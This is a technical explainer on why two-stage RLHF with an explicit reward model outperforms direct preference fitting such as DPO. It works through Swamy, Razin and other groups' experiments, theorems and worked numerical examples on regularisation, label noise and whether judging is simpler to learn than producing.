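Two-stage training may also win because its KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy, applies to whatever the policy writes, whereas the DPO loss includes only the completions in the dataset. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that direct fitting needs preference data covering every answer the policy could produce, while two-stage training can work with less coverage.

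Take the earlier case in which A beats B 80% of the time and nobody has judged C, and add a reference policy that writes A and B 30% of the time each and C 40% of the time. With β at 1, these two policies have the same, optimal DPO loss:

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays close | 44% | 11% | 45% | 0.11 |
| Drifts away | 4% | 1% | 95% | 0.71 |

A KL penalty on the policy's own samples would favour the first.

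Something like this drift happens in practice. Tang and colleagues found that training reduced the probability of the preferred answers in the dataset, and that direct fitting reduced it the most. The probability of the rejected answers fell even more, so the policy still got better at ranking the pairs. The lost probability must have gone to other answers, most of which had no labels. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, 2026) reports that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because supervised fine-tuning is not DPO.

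Swamy and colleagues accept that poor regularisation contributes to the gap but give four reasons why it cannot be all of it:

- Adding a KL penalty on the policy's own samples to DPO does not completely close the gap.
- SimPO, a direct method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks.
- Online methods also win on tasks where staying close to the reference hardly matters.
- Their own experiment used the same regulariser for both routes, and the gap remained.

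The fourth reason is weak. If Song and colleagues are right, the same DPO loss should regularise better when the pairs come from the policy, because the loss then covers the answers the policy is likely to write. Their account therefore implies a gap even when the losses are identical. The SimPO result is also indirect, because a direct method can do well on benchmarks and still trail an online one.

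The result with the added penalty is much better evidence, because part of the gap remains even after the penalty supplies the missing regularisation. Tang and colleagues also found that the online policies did better at equal KL divergence, when they had moved no further from the starting model. Poor regularisation probably explains only part of the gap.

### Is online optimisation easier?

In 2024 Shusheng Xu and colleagues argued that direct fitting is a harder optimisation problem because it has extra local minima, poor solutions where training can get stuck because no small change improves them. They compared DPO with PPO, which use different losses. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment both routes use the DPO loss, so different losses cannot explain this gap.

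The redundant samples might still make a good policy quicker to find, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku quicker to solve. To test this, Swamy and colleagues also generated and labelled samples for the posts used in supervised fine-tuning, which nearly tripled the training set for online DPO. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% at 1.4B and from 60.8% to 61.2% at 2.8B, but both changes are well within the noise.

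The result is evidence against the idea that adding more redundant samples keeps helping. It doesn't rule out that such samples help up to a point, which the original number had already reached. A stronger test would reduce the number of samples to find how few online DPO needs to keep its lead.

Swamy and colleagues also argue that imperfect optimisation affects both routes equally, but equal numbers of steps do not guarantee equal progress. A second pass of DPO raised the win rate by 2.5 points, so the first pass had not learned everything direct fitting could. The experiment does not show where further passes would have levelled off or whether they would have overfit. The original argument about different losses fails here, but the version about computing time is still possible, though weaker than before.

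### Do reward models make better use of broad data?

The best public reward models are trained on broader data than policies usually are. Perhaps a reward model can learn from comparisons between all sorts of answers, while a policy needs comparisons between answers similar to its own. Swamy and colleagues' preprint gives an example where this is true. A model can learn to judge routes through a maze just from comparisons in which routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all others, but to walk through the maze it must learn which direction is best at every point.

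Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons are broad in this sense because the summaries came from many models. Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrow dataset. The 1.4B starting model wrote two summaries of each post, and GPT-4o chose the winner. If breadth gave the reward model its advantage, the gap should shrink on this dataset.

| Method (1.4B) | Broad human data | Narrow GPT-4o data |
|---|---|---|
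| DPO | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3 | 65.2 |

Online DPO still improved the DPO model by 8.4 points, compared with 9.6 on the broad data. A reward model therefore does not need broad data to be useful, so the explanation cannot be complete.

The lead of online DPO from the starting model did shrink, from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because both methods now learn from the starting model's own summaries, and online DPO merely replaces GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's imitation of them. That reading is reasonable, but it also makes the first explanation plausible again. Once direct fitting had on-policy samples, it did about as well as online DPO had done in the main experiment. The improvement can't be credited to the samples alone, because GPT-4o now supplied the labels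 as well as the final verdicts. The experiment also didn't include a second pass of DPO on the narrow data, so some of the 8.4 points may come from extra training.

### Differences that remain between the two routes

The following points are readings of the design rather than findings of Swamy and colleagues, who did not test them separately.

Online DPO's pairs might be easier to learn from because they contrast more clearly. It trains on the best and worst of 25 summaries, while nobody selected the pairs in the human data for contrast. If the summaries' scores followed a normal distribution, the top and bottom of 25 would be 3.9 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two random draws.

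Extreme pairs may contribute to the gap, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0.1, the value used here, a token that is normally twice as likely as another becomes 1,024 times as likely. Most of the 25 summaries were therefore probably close variants of one another. Tang and colleagues also found that increasing the contrast within offline pairs did not help by itself, but having at least one of the two answers come from the starting model did. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, both versions of online DPO trained on the best and worst of eight answers, yet the version with an explicit reward model still won by 5.9 points.

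The reward model trained with ten times DPO's learning rate and half its batch size, so it took larger steps and twice as many. Swamy and colleagues chose the lower rate for DPO because DPO performed better with it. Even so, the reward model may have learned more from the comparisons because of these settings rather than because it is a reward model.

Both routes set β to 0.05, but that value had a somewhat different effect in each. For online DPO, Swamy and colleagues multiplied the network's raw token scores by ten before converting them to probabilities, to match the sampling temperature. A given change in the raw scores then has roughly ten times the effect on the loss, so the policy needs to change less to fit a pair. This probably made online DPO more conservative, though it is unclear whether that helped or hurt it.

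**The moving reference.** In the run that starts from the DPO model, the DPO model also becomes the reference policy. The new policy can therefore move away from the original starting model twice. In an idealised case where both rounds fit the same reward r exactly,

```
after round one:   π₁  ∝  ref · exp( r / β )
after round two:   π₂  ∝  π₁ · exp( r / β )  =  ref · exp( 2r / β )
```

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Two rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/2. In the earlier example with three completions, halving β raised the share of the best completion from 76% to 94% without any new information about people's preferences.

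Two passes of DPO kept the original reference model throughout, so the comparison between 59.3% and 52.2% at 1.4B mixes the effect of the reward model with that of a looser tie to the starting model. A second DPO pass with the reference reset would separate the two effects. The main comparison does not have this problem, because both policies stay tied to the starting model. At 2.8B, the run with the looser tie also did no better than online DPO from the starting model.

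### Cleaner labels and preference distillation

The reward model might also help by reducing noise in the labels. If 70% of people prefer summary A, a randomly chosen labeller has a 30% chance of preferring B. A good reward model combines evidence from many similar pairs and labels A the winner every time. DPO fits the same comparisons and could average out the noise too, so two-stage training gains an advantage here only if the reward model averages it out better.

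Zhang and colleagues tested whether such labels help without any new samples. They fitted an explicit reward model to the preference data, used it to estimate the probability p̂ that A beats B, and then trained the policy on the original pairs with a modified DPO loss:

```
target = α + (1 − α) · p̂
loss   = − average of [ target · log p(A beats B)
                        + (1 − target) · log p(B beats A) ]
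```

Here p is the policy's implied preference probability, and A is the summary that the labeller chose. When α is 1, this is ordinary DPO, which treats every label as certain. Lower values of α give more weight to the reward model's estimate, called a soft label. Training one model on another's probabilities is called distillation, which is why this method is called preference distillation.

A simpler remedy for noisy labels is constant label smoothing, which makes every label equally uncertain. Suppose the reward model gives A a 95% chance of being preferred in one pair and 55% in another. Smoothing at 0.3 sets both targets to 70%. Distillation with α = 0 keeps the targets at 95% and 55%, so the policy learns which comparisons were close.

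| Method | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO with constant smoothing | 54.7 |
| DPO | 63.3 |
| Preference distillation | 68.0 |
| Online DPO | 72.7 |

Distillation closed half of the gap between DPO and online DPO without generating new answers. It did less well when an implicit reward model supplied the soft labels. Softer labels are not useful in themselves, since constant smoothing made DPO worse. Swamy and colleagues had seen no clear way to use a reward model in direct fitting, but distillation provides one. It also shows that a reward model can help without on-policy samples, although the other half of the gap may depend on them.

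In theory, distillation can reduce the variance of the loss but add error from the reward model. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and the policy currently puts that figure at 60%. One labeller's choice produces a loss of 0.51 if they pick A or 0.92 if they pick B. The exact soft label always produces the weighted average, 0.63. Zhang and colleagues prove that exact soft labels never increase the variance of the loss. But a real reward model's estimates are inexact, so the researchers' error bound includes a penalty that grows with the reward model's mistakes.

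The penalty is visible when they deliberately reverse some of the labels:

| Reversed labels | DPO | Preference distillation | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

Online DPO's lead over DPO shrank as the labels got worse, and at 45% label noise online DPO ended far below the model it started from. If it won mainly by cleaning labels, we might expect its lead to have grown. Online DPO turns each of the reward model's predictions into a definite winner and loser, so a poor reward model leads it to treat wrong labels as certain, and repeated rounds can compound the errors. Distillation keeps the uncertainty and degrades less. Label cleaning therefore helps only while the reward model is reasonably accurate.

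An explicit reward model might clean labels better than a policy because it memorises them less readily. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on preference pairs with randomly assigned winners, starting from the same 1.4B network and using the same learning rate. After three passes through the data, the policy had memorised the random labels almost perfectly, while the reward model's accuracy remained at chance. They attribute the difference to the output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the reward model and 103 million in the policy.

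That count probably exaggerates the difference in what the two models can represent, since training also adjusts the underlying network, which has more than a billion parameters. An explicit model might memorise the labels too, given more passes or a higher learning rate. But a difference in how readily the two models memorise would still matter in practice, because developers usually train for only a pass or two.

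## The proposal that judging is simpler to learn than producing

Swamy and colleagues propose that two-stage training does better because a reward model has a simpler function to learn than a policy does. They argue that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so learning to judge summaries takes fewer comparisons. They call the reward model a verifier and the policy a generator, and say that a task has a generation-verification gap when the best verifier is simpler than the best generator.

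The hypothesis requires that the reward behind people's choices be simpler than the soft-optimal policy for that reward, and that reward models be able to learn simpler functions from fewer samples.

1. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons finds a relatively simple reward that explains them.
2. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that is soft-optimal for that reward.

The final policy therefore always comes from the small set of policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas direct fitting has to choose from every policy the network can represent. Reinforcement learning adds no information about people's preferences, so the data processing inequality still holds. The benefit comes from assuming that the reward is simple, which rules out most policies before any preference data are used.

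Swamy and colleagues present this as the one explanation of six that their experiments failed to falsify, which is weaker than a demonstration.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and P versus NP

The idea is older than language models. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer a reward function from the behaviour of someone who is maximising it. Suppose a developer wants a car to drive like a skilled driver. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy what the driver did in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the driver's goal, such as arriving quickly without hitting anything, and then searches for a policy that achieves it. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

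Direct fitting corresponds to behavioural cloning and two-stage training to inverse reinforcement learning, with comparisons in place of demonstrations. Some of the mathematics is also shared, since the soft-optimal policy comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes as the most popular formulation. Of the three advantages in the quotation, only succinctness matters much here. Robustness and transfer help when the environment changes, but a language model's environment is always the same, because each action adds a token to the text.

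Complexity theorists similarly believe that checking a solution can be easier than finding one, an idea that Swamy and colleagues trace to a 1956 letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with their size, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have efficient verifiers but no efficient generators.

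Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, turn one such problem into a reinforcement learning task. The agent receives a list of requirements, each of the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". It can give up at the first move for a reward of 0.5, or it can continue, set the variables one at a time, and earn 1 if every requirement holds at the end. A circuit with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates can check the final assignment. But the best first move depends on whether any assignment works, and deciding that is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP.

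This proves that a simple reward can have a very complex optimal policy, but not that summarisation is such a task. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and people write decent summaries without solving anything like this problem.

### Why a smaller search needs less data

Suppose the function to be learned belongs to a known class. In learning theory, a proper learner must return a member of that class, while an improper learner may return a function from a larger class that contains it. Here the class is the set of policies that are soft-optimal for simple rewards, so Swamy and colleagues describe two-stage training as proper learning and direct fitting as improper learning.

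A standard bound shows why this could matter. Suppose there are N candidate functions, one of them is exactly right, and the labels contain no errors. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with n random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). The probability that any bad candidate survives all n examples is then at most N · exp(−εn). To push this down to δ, it is enough to have

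```
n = ( ln N + ln(1/δ) ) / ε
```

With that many examples, any candidate that fits them all has an error of at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For an error of 10% and a δ of 5%, a class of 2²⁰ candidates (about a million) needs 169 examples, and a class of 2¹⁰⁰ needs 724. For noisy labels, such as human preferences, the bound has roughly ε² in place of ε, but the number of examples still grows with the logarithm of N.

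The logarithm also limits the benefit. Ruling out 99% of the candidates saves only 46 examples in this calculation. For two-stage training to save a lot of data, simple rewards must rule out all but a tiny fraction of policies.

Swamy and colleagues note that improper learning, which searches a larger class, sometimes takes less computing time, even though it needs more data. They suspect this trade-off is a bad one for preference training, where human labels are scarce.

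### Both models are the same network

Swamy and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that the explicit reward model and the policy are nearly the same network. There are therefore about as many possible reward models as policies, and the bound gives both the same data requirement. Ng and Russell implicitly assumed a much smaller class of rewards.

The bound is also useless for networks of this size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has about 2 to the power of 22 billion possible settings. For an error of 10%, the bound requires more than 150 billion comparisons, even without label noise. The main experiment produced a useful reward model with 92,900, so something other than the number of candidates must explain why these networks learn.

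Swamy and colleagues reply that training does not treat all the functions a network can represent equally. It tends to find simple ones, and it finds them from fewer samples. A variant of the bound shows how this could rescue the argument. Before seeing any data, give each function h a weight p(h), with the weights adding up to at most one. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all n examples satisfies

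```
error of h  ≤  ( ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / n
```

The number of examples needed now depends on the weight of the chosen function, not on the number of candidates. If a function described in b bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᵇ, a 20-bit function again needs about 169 examples and a 100-bit function about 724, even though both belong to the same enormous class. A reward model and a policy could therefore share a network and still need different amounts of data, if training favours simple functions and the good reward is simpler than the good policy.

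Swamy and colleagues cite several lines of research for this bias towards simplicity:

- In simple models such as linear classifiers, gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, although nothing in the loss asks for them.
- Deep networks learn smooth, slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, which researchers call spectral bias.
- Enlarging a network beyond the size at which it can fit its training data perfectly can make it more accurate on new data, a pattern known as double descent.
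- Some networks first memorise their training examples and much later learn the general rule. One explanation is that the rule takes a more efficient circuit.

This is good evidence for a general tendency, but none of it compares reward models with policies. The studies also define simplicity differently, including as small weights, smoothness and shallow circuits. A reward could be simpler than its optimal policy by one of these measures but not another.

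### A theorem about restricted direct fitting

Swamy and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 makes the idea of a restricted search precise. Let R_sim be any subset of the reward functions, and let Π(R_sim) be the set of policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in R_sim. Assume that the policy network can represent all of these policies exactly. Then finding the reward in R_sim that best fits the data, and using reinforcement learning to find its soft-optimal policy, gives the same result as fitting a policy directly to the data while choosing only from Π(R_sim).

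The theorem leaves out the reference policy, and its proof is short.

1. Take any reward r in R_sim. The log-probabilities of its soft-optimal policy are r(x, y) − log Z(x).
2. As in the derivation of DPO, log Z(x) cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two completions of the same prompt. The reward and its soft-optimal policy therefore predict the same preference probabilities and have the same loss on the data.
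3. Every policy in Π(R_sim) is soft-optimal for some reward in R_sim. A reward therefore has the lowest loss in R_sim exactly when its soft-optimal policy has the lowest loss in Π(R_sim).

In their preprint, Swamy and colleagues also assume that the logarithm of the best restricted policy is in R_sim, but the cancellation in step 2 makes this assumption unnecessary.

Theorem 2.2 required the reward class to match everything the policy network could represent. Here the policy network can represent far more than the set Π(R_sim), but two-stage training searches only within that set. If developers could restrict direct fitting to the same policies, they could skip the reward model. Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to do this, because identifying those policies requires solving a reinforcement learning problem for each reward.

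The theorem holds for any subset of rewards, so it does not prove that training finds simple ones. The "sim" in R_sim is only a label. If R_sim contained only rewards that favor summaries with an even number of letters, both procedures would still find the same absurd policy. The theorem also does not show that R_sim contains people's real preferences, or that direct fitting without the restriction would do any worse. Those claims depend on the evidence about simplicity and on the task.

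### Token scores depend on every continuation

A reward and its soft-optimal policy need not be equally simple, even though each reward has exactly one such policy. For example, a pair of large primes and their product determine each other, but multiplying the primes is far easier than factoring the product.

A language model gets its next-token probabilities from a score for each token. For a soft-optimal policy, these scores are soft Q-values:

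```
Q(s, a)   =  log of the sum of exp(r), over all completions
             that begin with the text s followed by the token a
π(a | s)  =  exp( Q(s, a) ) / sum of exp( Q(s, a′) ) over all tokens a′
```

The scores may also include a constant shared by all tokens at the same step, which has no effect on the probabilities.

Suppose a model writes two-word summaries of the post about the first date, where each word is one token and only four summaries are possible.

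| Summary | Reward | exp(reward) |
|---|---|---|
| first date | 1.79 | 6 |
| first trip | 0 | 1 |
| beach date | 1.39 | 4 |
| beach trip | 1.39 | 4 |

The soft Q-value of starting with "first" is ln(6 + 1) = 1.95, and that of starting with "beach" is ln(4 + 4) = 2.08. The policy therefore starts with "beach" 53% of the time, even though "first date" is the best summary. After "first", it writes "date" with probability 6/7, so the probability of "first date" is 7/15 × 6/7, or 40%.

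The 7 cancels in that product. Over a whole summary, the policy's log-probability is the reward minus a constant, so it is as simple as the reward. But the network has to build it from token scores, and each of those includes a sum that cancels only when the next token's score is added.

Now suppose people like "beach trip" less, and its exp(reward) falls from 4 to 1. This changes one entry in the reward table, but it also raises the probability of starting with "first" from 47% to 58%, even though people's opinion of the summaries that start with "first" hasn't changed.

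Real summaries in the experiment could be 53 tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The soft Q-value of the first token is then a sum over about 10²⁴⁴ continuations. An explicit reward model scores one finished summary without computing that sum. DPO fits soft Q-values, so in Swamy and colleagues' view it involves the full difficulty of learning the generator.

A sum with many terms can still be simple. If each token adds a fixed amount to the reward regardless of the other tokens, the continuations add the same constant to every option. The soft Q-value of a token is then its own contribution plus that constant, and the policy is as simple as the reward. The policy becomes more complicated than the reward when tokens interact, for example when a good opening makes a later sentence redundant.

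As in Shi and colleagues' two-token task, the reference policy can also create such interactions, because different opening words make different continuations likely.

Soft optimality can also be harder than ordinary optimality. In another of Feng and Zhong's tasks, the agent evaluates a logic circuit one gate at a time and earns a reward only if the final output is 1. The optimal policy is simple, because the agent can work through the gates in order without predicting the output. A soft-optimal policy should favour the gates that help if the output will be 1, but choose at random if it will be 0, since no action then earns a reward. Its probabilities therefore depend on the circuit's output, which is hard to compute in advance.

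### A completion that nobody compared

The earlier example, in which A beats B and B beats C 80% of the time, can show how a simple reward could help. Add a fourth completion, D, which never appears in a comparison. Suppose the reward model has a single adjustable weight w and calculates

```
r = w · f
```

where f is the number of important points a summary covers: 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and 3 for D. In both pairs the difference in f is 1, so the best fit has σ(w) = 0.8, which makes w equal to ln 4. The exponentials of the rewards for D, A, B and C are then 64, 16, 4 and 1. The soft-optimal policy writes D 75% of the time, A 19%, B 5% and C 1%.

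A policy fitted entry by entry has a separate score for each completion, with no connection between them. All four completions start at a probability of 25%. If people compared the two pairs equally often, gradient descent raises A's score by ln 4, lowers C's by the same amount, and leaves B's and D's unchanged. The policy then produces A 64% of the time, B 16%, C 4% and D 16%. It fits the comparisons perfectly but has learned nothing about D, whose share fell only because A's grew.

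Which policy is better depends on how much people value D. If they value it at three times ln 4, the policy with the simple reward gets an average reward of 3.72, compared with 2.66 for the other. If D is instead a rambling summary that people like no better than C, the policy with the simple reward gets only 0.59, compared with 2.00 for the other. A bias towards simplicity therefore helps only when the simple rule also holds for completions outside the data.

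The example also gives the reward model a feature and denies it to the policy. Without that difference, the advantage disappears:

| What training fits | Share of D |
|---|---|
| Reward with one weight on f | 75% |
| Reward with a separate score for each completion | 16% |
| Policy with one weight on f | 75% |
| Policy with a separate score for each completion | 16% |

The feature accounts for the whole difference, so it doesn't matter whether training goes through a reward model. Shi and colleagues make the same point more generally. If the reward and the policy are both linear in the same features of the whole completion, the two have the same best weights and need the same amount of data.

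### Direct fitting also favours simple functions

If gradient descent favours simple functions, it should favour simple policies as well as simple reward models. Direct fitting would then lean towards simple policies in practice, so it is misleading to say that it searches all policies. The proposal works only if simple policies differ from policies that are optimal for simple rewards, and if good summarisers belong to the second group.

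The soft Q-values give a reason to expect judging to be simpler to learn than producing. A language model can't put one weight on the number of points a summary covers, because the summary doesn't exist yet when the model writes the first word. At each step, it has to estimate which next word will lead to better coverage. Shi and colleagues found a difference in data requirements only after they made the policy choose one token at a time.

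Whether judging is simpler than producing depends on how simplicity is measured. As one reason for simplicity bias, Swamy and colleagues cite a suggestion that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that favours functions with short programs, however long they take to run. Measured by program length, the soft-optimal policy is nearly as simple as the reward. Adding instructions to list every completion, score them all and calculate the probabilities turns a short program for the reward into one for the policy that is only slightly longer, though it would take far too long to run in practice. The proposal therefore needs a measure that counts computation, such as circuit depth.

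The arguments from complexity theory concern policies built from scratch, but preference training starts from a pretrained model that already writes reasonable summaries. That model may need only a small, simple change, such as making one style of summary more common. The amount of data needed to learn this change, relative to the amount needed to turn the same model into a judge, depends on how complex the two changes are. The results on circuits don't compare the complexity of these changes.

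Shi and colleagues found some direct evidence that explicit reward models need less data. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same supervised version of GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs. As the number of comparisons fell, the explicit reward models did better than the implicit ones, both for general quality and for safety. This does not show that simplicity is the cause, because any other reason for explicit reward models to generalise better could produce the same result.

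### What the proposal predicts

If the proposal is right, an explicit reward model should predict held-out human choices better than a policy fitted to the same comparisons, because the reward model has a simpler function to learn. A reward model much smaller than the policy should also work nearly as well as a large one. Both results would support the proposal, but the first would also follow from any other account in which explicit reward models generalise better.

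Swamy and colleagues also predict that two-stage training should lose its advantage with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would determine the best policy directly. In the preprint, however, the lead stayed roughly constant as they changed the size of the dataset. They suggest that the reward model may learn a more complicated function as the data grow. That is possible, but it makes the prediction hard to test, because neither a constant nor a shrinking lead would count against the proposal at any realistic dataset size.

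If the proposal is right, the lead should also persist when the prompts, the labellers or the source of the summaries change, because none of these affects how hard judging is relative to producing. The lead was smaller in the experiment with narrow data, which does not fit this prediction. Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the smaller lead is separate from the proposal.

Varying the length of the task is a better test. Longer tasks, such as extended conversations or software agents' work, should increase the advantage of training a reward model first, because each choice has more possible consequences. Very short answers should remove most of that advantage. If the answer is a single token, there are no continuations to sum over, so the soft Q-value equals the reward.

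The advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as producing. Suppose the reward is a summary's overlap with a particular human-written summary that the model never sees. A perfect judge would need to store that hidden text for every post, and a policy with the same information could copy it out. Two-stage training should then do no better than direct fitting, even though the networks and training procedure are the same.

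## The competing account: policies judge by surface wording

Explicit reward models usually rank unseen answers better than implicit ones fitted to the same comparisons. Both sides of the debate accept this but disagree about why. Razin and colleagues, whose paper also appeared at ICLR in 2026, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on people's preferences being simple. They argue that an implicit reward model scores an answer largely by its particular words, whereas an explicit one scores the network's internal representation of the answer, which is closer to its meaning.

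### Explicit reward models rank unseen answers better

Swamy and colleagues fitted three reward models to the same comparisons of summaries, starting from the same network, and tested them on comparisons held back from training.

| Reward model | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit, from DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Implicit, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Explicit | 0.593 | 0.610 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. Swamy and colleagues mostly call this measure validation likelihood, but sometimes accuracy. If it is the average probability that a model gives to the recorded choice, the measure may be unfair to DPO, because a β of 0.05 shrinks DPO's scores. Even when A's log-ratio exceeds B's by 2, DPO implies only a 52.5% chance that people prefer A.

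Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Swamy and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of N summaries. As N grew, the win rates came to rank in the same order as in the table, whether the samples came from the supervised model or the DPO policy. Picking among the DPO policy's samples with DPO's own implicit reward model improved the output, but picking with an explicit one improved it significantly more.

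Dropping the reference policy closes 0.041 of the 0.067 gap in the table at 1.4B and 0.053 of the 0.065 gap at 2.8B, more than switching to an explicit reward model does. The simpler-verifier proposal and Razin and colleagues' account both mainly address the remaining gap.

The earlier finding comes from Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward model on each of three public preference datasets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out comparisons from the training dataset, and in more than 90% on other datasets. Across five such changes of data, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

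Two further tests by Lin and colleagues each changed one thing. In one, the reward models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and scored summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but newer models wrote the answers. The explicit model did better in both.

The studies disagree about ordinary held-out data. Lin and colleagues found no consistent difference, but Swamy and colleagues did, as did Razin and colleagues. The amount of training data may partly explain this. Razin and colleagues used only 2,000 chat comparisons, and Shi and colleagues also saw the advantage of explicit reward models appear as data became scarce.

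### What one training step changes

Razin and colleagues calculate how a single training step on one comparison changes the score of another answer. To make this manageable, they freeze the network that produces the hidden representations, so training changes only the final layer.

For an explicit reward model, let h(y) be the representation of the prompt followed by answer y, and let u be the weights of the added linear layer. The reward is the dot product u · h(y), which is large when the two lists of numbers point in similar directions. A gradient step of size η on the Bradley-Terry loss adds η · g · [h(A) − h(B)] to u. Here g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome, B beating A. The reward of a new answer y therefore changes by

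```
η · g · h(y) · [ h(A) − h(B) ]
```

The new answer gains if its representation is more like A's than B's. Its words matter only through their effect on the representation.

An implicit reward model has a separate row of weights U_v for every token v in the vocabulary. After a prompt x, the network scores each token v as U_v · h(x) and converts the scores into probabilities. If A and B are single tokens, the step adds η · g · β · h(x) to the row for A, subtracts the same amount from the row for B, and leaves every other row unchanged.

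Suppose people prefer "yes" to "no" in answer to a prompt, and the model could also answer "certainly" or "nope". The table below uses invented two-number representations, chosen so that answers with similar meanings are close together. Explicit changes are in units of ηg and implicit ones in units of ηgβ², with h(x) scaled to length 1.

| Answer | Representation | Starting probability | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
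|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 40% | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| certainly | (0.8, 0.3) | 30% | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| no | (−1, 0) | 20% | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| nope | (−0.7, 0.4) | 10% | −1.4 | −0.2 |

The explicit model has learned something about all four answers from one comparison. The implicit model has lowered the reward of "certainly", although it means the same as "yes". "Yes" started out more likely than "no", so it gains more probability than "no" loses. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the other words lose the difference. "Certainly" and "nope" lose the same proportion of their probability, so the implicit model still gives them equal rewards.

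With longer answers, every token of the new answer interacts with every token of A and of B. For the token at position k in the new answer and the one at position l in A, the interaction is the product of two numbers. One is the dot product of the representations of the text before each token. The other is a coefficient:

```
ρ = (1 if the two tokens are the same, otherwise 0)  −  p  −  q  +  m
```

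Here p is the probability of the new answer's token in A's context, q is the probability of A's token in the new answer's context, and m measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap. The implicit reward changes by ηgβ² times the sum of these interactions with A, minus the corresponding sum for B.

The coefficient is positive when the tokens match. When they differ, it tends to be negative if each would have been likely in the other's place. For "certainly" and "yes" in the example, it is 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3, or −0.4. Synonyms often fit the same slot in a sentence, so raising the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. Training an implicit model to prefer A can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase of A and raise the score of a paraphrase of B. The formula for an explicit model has no such coefficient.

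### A theorem about unseen words

Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues turns the one-token case into a general result. It assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, every answer is a single token, and both reward models can rank all the training pairs correctly. Gradient descent with a small enough step size then brings both models to perfect training accuracy. On any test pair where neither answer appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% at every step. The explicit model can do much better if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

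The proof treats both problems as logistic regression.

1. For the explicit model, the input for each pair is h(A) − h(B). For the implicit model, it is a large table with a copy of h(x) in A's row, its negative in B's row and zeros elsewhere. Since some choice of weights ranks every training pair correctly, gradient descent drives both losses towards zero.
2. The row of a token that never appears as a training answer receives no gradient, so it keeps its starting value. The reference policy is the starting model, so the rewards of two unseen tokens always remain equal. A tie counts as half, which gives 50%.
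3. The explicit model's weights gradually turn towards the max-margin separator, the shortest list of weights that puts A at least one point ahead of B in every training pair. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every test pair that this separator does.

Better representations would not change this for the implicit model, even if the network perfectly encoded the meaning of "certainly", because the implicit model never uses the representation of the text after that word.

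Freezing the network also removes one of the implicit model's ways to generalise. In ordinary training, the step on "yes" and "no" would also move h(x) towards U_yes − U_no. That would favour "certainly" over "nope" if the row of weights for "certainly" resembled the row for "yes", as it might well in a pretrained model. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the whole network adds terms to their formulas. Their experiments do train the whole network, and they argue from the results that these terms do not cancel the effect.

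The theorem concerns one-token answers, for which the soft Q-value is the reward itself. The simpler-verifier proposal therefore gives no reason for an explicit reward model to have an advantage in this case. Razin and colleagues show that an explicit model can still have a large advantage, at least in ranking.

### Paraphrases of agreement and disagreement

In their first experiment on wording, Razin and colleagues used questions about whether a language model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers expressing agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four expressing disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". They trained both kinds of reward model to score agreement above disagreement on 80 prompts. They tested the models on those prompts and 40 new ones, using the original answers and paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

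| Answers | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | New | 1 | 0.019 |

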